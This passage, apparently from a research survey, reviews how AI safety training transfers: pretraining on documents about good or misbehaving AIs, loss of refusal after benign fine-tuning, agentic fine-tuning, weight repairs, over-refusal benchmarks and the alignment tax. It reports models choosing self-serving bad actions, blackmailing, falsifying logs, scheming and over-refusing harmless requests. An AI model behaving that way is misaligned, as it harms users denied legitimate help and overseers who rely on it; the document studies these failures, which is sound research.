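That best-behaved model had learned from documents instead of rewards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in situations where an AI could gain by misbehaving. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

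| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

For each article question, a language model wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and makes the good one. The fall from 45% to 9% therefore shows mainly that the model learned what the documents taught. No documents matched the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% is evidence of transfer. This is transfer between similar questions, though, because the same model wrote both sets and both offer two choices about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The documents about misbehaving AIs had no effect on answers to the textbook questions.

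Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using data from Olmo 3. With a system prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the bad action on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Most of the benefit survived, but on the textbook questions the rate for the model trained on the good documents rose from 6% to between 7% and 11%, depending on the system prompt.

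Tice and colleagues attribute this loss to a mismatch in the data. Their documents cover deception and the pursuit of power, but the Olmo safety examples mostly teach a model to refuse requests for toxic or dangerous content. If they are right, refusal training does little to improve conduct in these other areas and may slightly worsen it. The experiment cannot confirm this because no twin model received the same later training without the safety examples. Further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code had little effect on the rates.

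### The same documents in a reasoning model

In an OpenAI study, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested these documents on a more capable model. They trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs. A second copy received the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third received none. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. They left out safety training so that it could not hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents.

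The three models ranked in the expected order on the two-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller than Tice and colleagues found. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are a little less like the documents.

The two kinds of document led to similar results in seven chat evaluations, with two exceptions. The model with the good documents behaved better in a blackmail scenario, and the model with the bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult situations. Both models did at least as well as the one without documents on all seven evaluations. Korbak and colleagues suggest that any text about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the AIs in the text behave well or badly.

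In the agentic tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on the good documents did best on some tests, such as one about falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking a long document. There was no overall transfer to these tests, positive or negative, which fits the prediction that transfer weakens with distance from the training data.

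Scores on all the chat evaluations except blackmail also rose during reinforcement learning, although this training included no safety examples. Better reasoning seems to improve scores on many alignment tests. This is another reason to compare models with the same amount of reinforcement learning, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did.

### Why the results differ

Anthropic's results are fairly encouraging, since the documents that Kutasov and colleagues used improved conduct even in agentic tests. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether such effects survive later training. The table compares the four studies.

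| Study | Training data | Training afterwards | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewarded conversations | None before the main tests | Chat and agentic | Broad improvement |
| Korbak and colleagues | Documents about various AIs | Reasoning training, no safety examples | Two-choice, chat and agentic | Effect only near the documents |
| Tice and colleagues | The same kind of documents, usually more of them | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with refusal examples | Two-choice | Large effect, slightly weaker after later training |
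| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about Claude's values, stories about good AIs | Chat training, then reinforcement learning on harmlessness | Mostly staged agentic scenarios | Large, lasting effect |

Differences in the tests explain much of the apparent conflict between Tice and Korbak. When Korbak and colleagues used the original two-choice questions, they found an effect in the same direction. Tice and colleagues could not run realistic agentic tests because their models were too weak, so their results are consistent with the effect failing to transfer to such tests.

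The two OpenAI studies used similar kinds of tests, so differences in testing probably don't explain their conflicting results. Both used impossible coding tasks, tests of scheming, deception in conversations from real use, and compliance with OpenAI's model spec. The versions may have differed, but the trait rewards improved scores on the same kinds of tests for which the documents made little difference.

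Later training is a more likely cause. Korbak and colleagues trained on the documents first and then did long reasoning training, which affected behaviour more than the documents did. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed the trait conversations into the reinforcement learning itself and ran their main tests when it ended, so no later training could weaken the new behaviour before those tests. They also note that their model had no earlier training on synthetic documents, so the gains did not depend on it.

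Anthropic's results may not count against this explanation, even though the benefit of its documents survived reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behaviour and so would have reinforced what the documents taught. The reasoning training in OpenAI's study rewarded correct answers, which did not particularly reinforce the character the model had read about.

The type of training data may also matter. Rewards act directly on a model's own answers, while a document describes what some other AI did. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar difference with bad behaviour. They searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the persona patterns behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably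 make models misaligned, but training on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

Yet training on documents can work, as it did for Anthropic. One difference is that Anthropic's documents explain the values of Claude, the character that the model then plays in chat training, while those from Tice and colleagues describe many fictional AIs, including a data-centre monitor called Astra. OpenAI's later training did not teach the model to behave like them. Li and colleagues had success with documents about a model spec when they followed them with chat examples of the behaviour, which may have taught the model that the documents applied to it.

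The studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. When Korbak and colleagues used a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the good documents led to better behaviour than the bad ones. Anthropic relied heavily on such staged scenarios, so the studies may disagree partly because they gave them different weight.

None of these studies isolated any one of the differences, so the causes remain uncertain. Further training Jagadeesh and colleagues' model on only mathematics and code would show whether rewarded traits survive the kind of training that followed the documents in OpenAI's study. Adding a short stage of good chat examples between the documents and the reasoning training would show whether the documents failed because the model never connected them with its own conduct.

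## What further fine-tuning for a new domain does to refusal

Organisations often fine-tune a released model before they use it. For example, a hospital might train one on medical questions, or a publisher might train one on Portuguese text. This changes the model's weights after its safety training, so the model may stop refusing even the plain English requests it used to refuse. Most of the experiments so far tested whether refusal extends to new inputs, but this section is about whether the model keeps refusing at all.

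Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce errors on the new examples. If none of those examples contains a harmful request, the training does not penalise changes that weaken refusal. Most of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Freezing does not prevent forgetting, because the model's behaviour depends on both sets.

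Suppose a chat model fulfils 5% of harmful requests before medical training and 30% afterwards, while an otherwise identical model with the same medical training but no safety training fulfils 60%. The medical data raised harmful compliance by 25 points, so they transferred negatively to refusal. But the rate is still 30 points lower than in the model without safety training, so the transfer from safety training remains positive. If the first model had completely forgotten its safety training, it would also fulfil 60%. Most studies compare a model only with its own results before the new training, which shows how much protection was lost but not how much is left.

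### Harmless data can weaken refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first reported the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of harmless everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average, whereas deliberately training a model on harmful examples can remove nearly all of its refusals.

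*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful compliance rose in both small open models trained on versions of the same two collections without any safety-related questions. The researchers then tested whether the content of the data or the process of fine-tuning was responsible. They kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones that the model, Llama 3.2, had written itself. Training on its own answers reduced safety far less, and with the Dolly questions the model became slightly safer after one pass through the data.

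The damage seems to depend more on how much the new answers differ from what the model would have written anyway than on whether they are all helpful. If training only on helpful answers taught a model to help with everything, the self-written answers would probably have done similar damage, since they responded to the same harmless questions and were probably nearly all helpful too. Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work in which examples containing lists or mathematical formats weakened safety most, so the form of the examples may matter as well as their subject.

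### Medicine, law and finance

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on questions from medicine, law and finance, then gave each 200 harmful requests. The table shows the share of these requests that each model did not refuse, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before | After medicine | After law | After finance |
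|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama (1 billion) | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Medical training weakened refusal most, and legal training hardly changed it. The format of the data, rather than the subject, may explain the difference, because the medical data consisted of short multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, while the legal data contained long documents. TinyLlama refused nothing even before this training. In the other two models, failures to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 points, including runs with misleading text added to the data. These models therefore kept most of their refusals, though a rise from 1.5% to 11.8% would still matter to a hospital.

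### Training in another language

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues varied only the language of the fine-tuning data. They translated 1,000 harmless English questions and answers into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time. They tested each model on harmful requests in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on. These are the harmful compliance rates for the smallest model in each family, before and after fine-tuning.

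| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same |
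| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training Gemma and Llama in Portuguese or Hindi weakened refusal in English more than training them in English did. Refusal can also weaken only in the new language. After training in Portuguese, the larger Gemma 3 4B fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. It usually fulfilled fewer in English after training in another language, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem.

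Some of the increase outside English may come from greater fluency in the new language, since the models usually started out fulfilling fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English. Greater fluency can't explain why Gemma 3 1B became so much more compliant with harmful requests in English, where its compliance with harmless requests barely changed.

Qwen's improvement is also doubtful, because the smallest Qwen model became less willing to answer harmless requests too, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect its general ability was collapsing. However, two larger Qwen models also became less compliant in a smaller test with gentler training, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama became more compliant in English. The same new data can therefore weaken refusal in one family of models and strengthen it in another, which fits the theory's prediction that distance between domains does not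 determine transfer on its own.

Further training to add a new kind of input doesn't always damage a model's refusal of harmful text requests. Xu and colleagues found no such damage in their vision-language models. But even training on safety data can overwrite earlier refusals, which may have happened in two of the audio models that Yang and colleagues trained.

### Training a model to act

Agentic training makes a model better at completing tasks, including harmful ones. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that five chat models all completed harmful tasks more often after training on harmless demonstrations of browsing the web or writing code. The table gives results before and after training for three models on web tasks and two on coding tasks.

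| Model and tasks | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, coding | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

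Much of the increase in harmful completions comes from the models getting better at the tasks, although Hahm and colleagues describe it as a loss of alignment. After training, Qwen completed four times as many harmful web tasks even though it also refused more of them. Before training, it had neither refused nor completed most of these tasks. Llama refused less often, but its harmful completions rose by 38 points while its refusals fell by 24, so at least 14 points of the rise must come from tasks it had previously tried and failed. Forgetting is clearer in the coding tests, where all five models refused less often after training.

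The agents could still refuse. Before the new training, all of Llama's refusals on harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, Llama was much more likely to begin by carrying out the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced its replies to start with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its completion rate on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%.

They then searched automatically for better opening words. In each of 20 rounds, a language model proposed five openings. The researchers scored each by adding the share of harmless tasks completed to the share of harmful tasks refused, and used the best to guide the next round. With the chosen openings, refusal of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68 points on the web and 45 points in coding, while completion of harmless tasks fell by only about 2 points. Classifiers applied to the models' activations also still detected harmful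 words in the requests. The training had mainly weakened the step from detecting harm to starting a refusal.

Refusal is only part of an agent's safety, and other safe behaviour may last better. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that carry some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen2.5 guessed a dose and updated the record. After the training, it asked the user for the new dose.

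All 19 open models that Plaut tried scored poorly on safety, so their developers' training had left little to forget. Plaut therefore gave four of them new safety training on these tasks, using DPO on pairs in which the preferred run was safer. A second round of DPO then preferred the more helpful run. Plaut measured how much safety survived as

persistence = [safety(S, then H) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)]

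Here S is training on safety and H is training on helpfulness. A persistence of zero means the model ended up no safer than one trained only on helpfulness, and a persistence of one means it kept the whole safety gain. When helpfulness training followed safety training, the average persistence was 0.84. In the opposite order, safety training wiped out nearly all the gains in helpfulness, with an average persistence of 0.11 or less.

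Plaut doubts that DPO's pull towards the starting model explains the result, because the first round had the same pull and changed the models much more. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective. Plaut also suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap on these tasks, so a safe agent needs little change to become more helpful. Yet across all the training runs, the safer models were consistently less helpful.

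These results are compatible with those of Hahm and colleagues. Plaut's models learned safety and helpfulness on the same kind of agentic task, whereas Hahm and colleagues' models had learned to refuse mainly in chat and were then trained on agentic tasks with nothing to refuse. Whether a model retains a behaviour may depend on how it learned it. This may also explain why the broader good conduct that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained partly survived training on bad medical advice.

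### Why the size of the damage is uncertain

The random seed for a training run, which determines such things as the order of the examples, can considerably change how often the resulting model fulfills harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%. A researcher who trained only one model with each of two methods could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of the method.

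Scoring can introduce much larger errors. Paramkusham at first reported that legal training had raised Llama's rate of non-refusal to 70%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model had started writing curly ones. The corrected rate was 10%.

A model that has lost the ability to write proper answers can also look unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with single letters. The safety classifier judged many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives the user no help. In the version of Qwen3 4B that did best on the science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. When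 Qwen3 4B was instead trained on school mathematics with written-out solutions, the rate fell to 8%.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on another set of harmful requests. Over the course of training, safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery in their models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend choosing training settings by how well the model learns its new task, as a developer would, and checking that its answers are coherent before judging whether they are safe.

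### Mixing refusals into the new data

The most direct remedy is to include some safety examples in the new training. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the examples that help most when a developer can add only a few. They sorted 2,483 public safety examples by type of harm and kept only refusals of harmful requests. They drew equally from each type, mixed them with 20,000 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. The table shows the average harm of the model's answers to harmful requests, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

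| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals, balanced by type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Pham and colleagues halved the harm score by adding 150 selected refusals, less than 1% of the data. This supports the prediction that a small amount of target data can have a large effect, but over-refusal also rose as they added more. Careful selection mattered little once there were several hundred examples. The main experiment appears to have used the base version of Llama 2. If so, the examples taught the model to refuse rather than preserving an earlier ability. Selected refusals also worked better than random safety examples in chat models that already had safety training. With 100 examples added, the chat version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 0.70 with selected refusals and 0.83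 with random examples.

Safety data with few refusals can make a model refuse even less. Paramkusham mixed the domain data with preferred answers from a public collection of chats, most of which were helpful answers rather than refusals. For Gemma 2, this raised the non-refusal rate after medical training by a further 45 points. Three otherwise identical runs on finance data produced non-refusal rates of 2%, 15% and 70%. The chat answers were part of the problem, since training Gemma on them alone raised its non-refusal rate from 1.5% to 24.5%.

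### Restoring refusal without retraining

A developer who already has an adapted model can try to repair its weights directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called SPECTRA, which needs both the original model and the adapted one.

1. Find the refusal direction, r, in the original model.
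2. Run harmful requests through the adapted model, and find the few directions in which one layer's output is most active.
3. Change that layer's weights, W, to W + α r rᵀ Π W. Here Π keeps only the part of the output that lies in the directions from step 2, and α sets the strength of the change.

The repair changes the layer's output from h to h + α(rᵀΠh)r. This pushes the output towards refusal in proportion to how strongly its harm-related part already points that way. A harmless request should activate the harm-related directions only weakly, so the layer's output should hardly change.

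Chhabra and colleagues tested the repair on publicly available models that others had adapted from Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The table shows each model's compliance with harmful requests from its own field.

| Adapted model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% |
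| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The repair improved safety in all three fields, although it used no medical, legal or financial safety data. These figures leave out the models before adaptation, so they don't show whether the repair restored the original level of safety. False refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions changed by no more than 1.3 points in any model, but this is a weak test of over-refusal because few ordinary instructions resemble harmful ones. The finance version of Gemma gained the most in safety but lost 5 points on a reading test.

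Other repairs can reduce a model's ability much more. SafeLoRA compares the weights of a safety-trained model with those of its base model to estimate which changes made it safe. Where the changes from new training depart too far from that pattern, it adjusts them to fit. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 46% to 68%, and its rate of harmful answers from 5.1% to 6.9%. The safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 50%, so most of the gain from fine-tuning was lost. Another version kept the accuracy at 68% with 3.2% harmful answers. But on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned model and nearly twice as likely to give a harmful answer.

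## Where safety training does harm: over-refusal and lost ability

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, get worse at mathematics, or become less safe in settings its safety examples did not cover. Each of these counts as negative transfer only if the same model would have done better without the safety training. Most published over-refusal rates describe finished models, with no version that skipped safety training for comparison, so they show how common over-refusal is but not how much of it safety training caused.

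### Harmless requests that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. They come in ten kinds, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games and the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are harmful and differ from the harmless ones by small edits, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". They identify models that do well on the harmless questions only because they answer everything.

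The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 22%. When asked about video games or sport, it usually acknowledged that the setting was harmless but still refused. GPT-4 refused only 6.4% outright (16 questions), and 13 of those questions were about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words.

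The system prompt, as well as training, affected how often the models refused. Llama 2 refused 38% of the questions with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model raised its refusal rate from under 1% to 9.6%.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. A model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five that should be harmless, and three other models voted to discard any that were still harmful. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% of the resulting 80,000 requests, and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Newer models usually refused less. The ideal refusal rate may be above zero, however. Cui and colleagues estimated that about 2% of the requests were still harmful after the vote, but when Neuwinger and colleagues had a model check OR-Bench prompts, it classified around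 20% as harmful.

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggests that making a model safer also makes it over-refuse. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, most from 2023 and 2024, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues counted a model as safe only when it rejected a harmful request, so a general tendency to refuse raises both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted any answer without harmful content as safe. By their measure, Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 12% of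 harmful ones.

### Rates in recent models

Neuwinger and colleagues tested recent open models on harmless counterparts of harmful requests in up to 60 languages. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused. Some requests are short and direct, and others copy the elaborate framing of adversarial prompts. The last column covers harmless requests placed inside the wording of known jailbreaks.

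| Model | Direct | Adversarial framing | Jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.5% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31.8% | 45.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 4.6% | 6.1% | 16.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 25.1% | 29.6% | 8.7% |

Human raters disputed many of the "harmless" labels, but the differences between columns are still informative. Jailbreak wording is a familiar sign of a harmful request, and four of the models refused harmless requests far more often when they were written this way. Apertus, a Swiss model, refused them less often. It also fulfilled 24.6% of *harmful* requests in jailbreak wording, compared with less than 0.1% for Qwen3.5, so it had probably not learned to associate this wording with harm.

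Commercial developers publish less detail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports the opposite trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on security-related coding tests but also over-refused more. Claude Opus 5 did well on both kinds of request in single-turn tests, where Anthropic places its over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model.

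A user may also get a refusal that did not come from the model. Fable 5.1 runs behind separate classifiers, which Anthropic expects to keep blocking some harmless security work. These blocks are a real problem for users, but they aren't evidence about how the model's own training transferred.

### Languages and professions

The leading models now refuse almost no ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models in nine languages, collecting 3,600 answers from each model. GPT-4o refused no questions in English or German, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, which is six and eight refusals if the answers were spread evenly over the languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Most medical questions do not sound dangerous, though, so these results are weak evidence of how often models refuse questions about toxicology or overdose.

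Refusals of harmless requests are more common in some other multilingual tests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports an average of 9.8% for low-resource languages. The reasons for these refusals may also vary by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to rewrite hateful sentences without the hate. Swear words appeared in more than 30% of the Spanish requests that Qwen2.5 7B wrongly refused, but in only about 4% to 8% of the wrongly refused French requests across the models. The paper concludes that swearing triggers the Spanish refusals and that the models misread the meaning of the French sentences, but the Spanish sentences may simply contain more swearing, whether refused or not.

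Lawyers and security specialists can get more refusals when they say who they are. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a legal office could run on its own computers. The models refused more harmless requests about crime when the prompt invoked legal authority. The paper cites a similar result from cybersecurity, where explicit authorisation increased refusals. Both results were unexpected. One possible reason is that people who write jailbreaks often claim authority they do not have, so models have come to associate such claims with harm.

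Names of social groups can also trigger refusals. In tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. Hate speech names the same groups, so a model that has learned to refuse hate speech may also refuse harmless prompts that name them.

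These cases all fit the third prediction from transfer theory, that safety training does harm where familiar cues call for a different response. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that refuse to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The cue here is rule-breaking rather than a particular word. The request does involve breaking a rule, so a model can understand it perfectly and still be wrong to refuse. Better reading of context would help with the can of coke, but here the model also has to judge whether the rule deserves to be followed.

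### Over-refusal before and after safety training

Some experiments do include a twin. In the experiments on images and past-tense requests, refusal examples raised over-refusal by up to 91 and 58 percentage points, respectively. In a broader comparison, Neuwinger and colleagues gave released chat models further supervised training on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless counterparts of the harmful requests, and general instructions, followed by DPO. The table shows over-refusal before this training, after the supervised stage, and after DPO.

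| Model | Harmless counterparts (direct) | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 35.7% → 24.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 26.4% → 49.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 27.4% → 34.6% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 45.6% → 38.4% |

Llama ended 20 points worse on OR-Bench than the released model, which is negative transfer relative to that baseline. Whether Olmo got better or worse depends on the test. In general, over-refusal rose where it had been low and fell where it had been high, as if training had moved every model towards the level of caution in the new data.

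Neuwinger and colleagues also trained the Apertus 8B base model, which had no earlier safety fine-tuning. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 2.1% to 23.7%. But on the harmless requests with adversarial framing, its refusal rate fell from 44.3% to 5.5%, perhaps because a base model's rambling, unhelpful answers can be mistaken for refusals.

The form of the safety examples affects how often models over-refuse. A typical refusal contains a statement such as "I can't help with that" and a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on the reason alone refused fewer harmless requests. Across four model families and four sets of harmful requests, removing the statement caused no consistent rise in harmful compliance. Safe completions change the goal of training as well as the wording, and OpenAI found in controlled experiments that they improved both safety and helpfulness.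 Over-refusal therefore seems to come partly from the training method, as the fifth prediction allows, and developers can reduce it without giving up safety.

### Lost ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this idea, the "alignment tax", to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. In the best-known early example, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback in 2022 to produce InstructGPT. The model became better at following instructions but scored lower on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Adding ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. This training taught much more than safety, so the loss resulted from the procedure as a whole.

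Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested safety data more directly in *Safety Tax*. They took three 32-billion-parameter models that others had trained to reason at length, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One set of examples had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

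| Model | Safety examples | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| | Immediate refusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| | Long reasoning | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| | Immediate refusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| | Long reasoning | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| | Immediate refusal | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| | Long reasoning | 41.4% | 30.5% |

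Fine-tuning s1.1 on 1,000 immediate refusals cut its average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model it was built from scored 40.8%, so the refusals more than erased the gain from its reasoning training. This is negative transfer in the strict sense, because each model is compared with itself before the refusal training.

It is less clear that the safety content of the examples caused the loss. The immediate refusals also taught the models to think very briefly, which would hurt their mathematics even if the examples had nothing to do with safety. Huang and colleagues did not train a control on harmless questions with equally brief reasoning. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, since *Mitigating Safety Tax* cites other work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. It may matter more how familiar the data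 are to the model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that data close to a model's own style do less damage. The distilled DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, whose answers came from a closely related model. Similarly, in the experiments on harmless fine-tuning data, models lost less of their refusal when they trained on their own answers. But the DeepSeek model also gained little safety from SafeChain, and LIMO lost eight points without gaining any.

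*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of ability that training on safety data "will inevitably" cause. Other results suggest it is avoidable. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained refusal back into Llama, multiple-choice scores mostly changed by less than a point. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait-trained model improved on science questions, though possibly by chance. The models that Neuwinger and colleagues trained further lost 7 to 16 points on school mathematics, but the researchers suspect that the general instructions in the training mixture caused the drop. The Apertus base model, which had less mathematical skill to lose, dropped only 3 points.

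Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the loss of ability. The survey describes work by Lin and colleagues in which merging models was the most effective remedy, and *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. It measures the safety tax as the drop in performance relative to the same model before safety training, which is the comparison the theory requires.

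### An instruction that backfired in Japanese

The most serious possible harm is that safety training makes a model less safe elsewhere. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) describes an apparent case called "alignment backfire". Ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a facility where an authority figure makes increasingly coercive demands, including forced intimacy and silence. Some, all or none of the agents received a prompt of about 200 tokens that told them to refuse to participate in harm and to protect vulnerable people. In English, groups in which every agent had the prompt averaged much lower on an index of group pathology than groups without it (g = −1.84 standard deviations). In Japanese, they averaged higher (g = +0.77).

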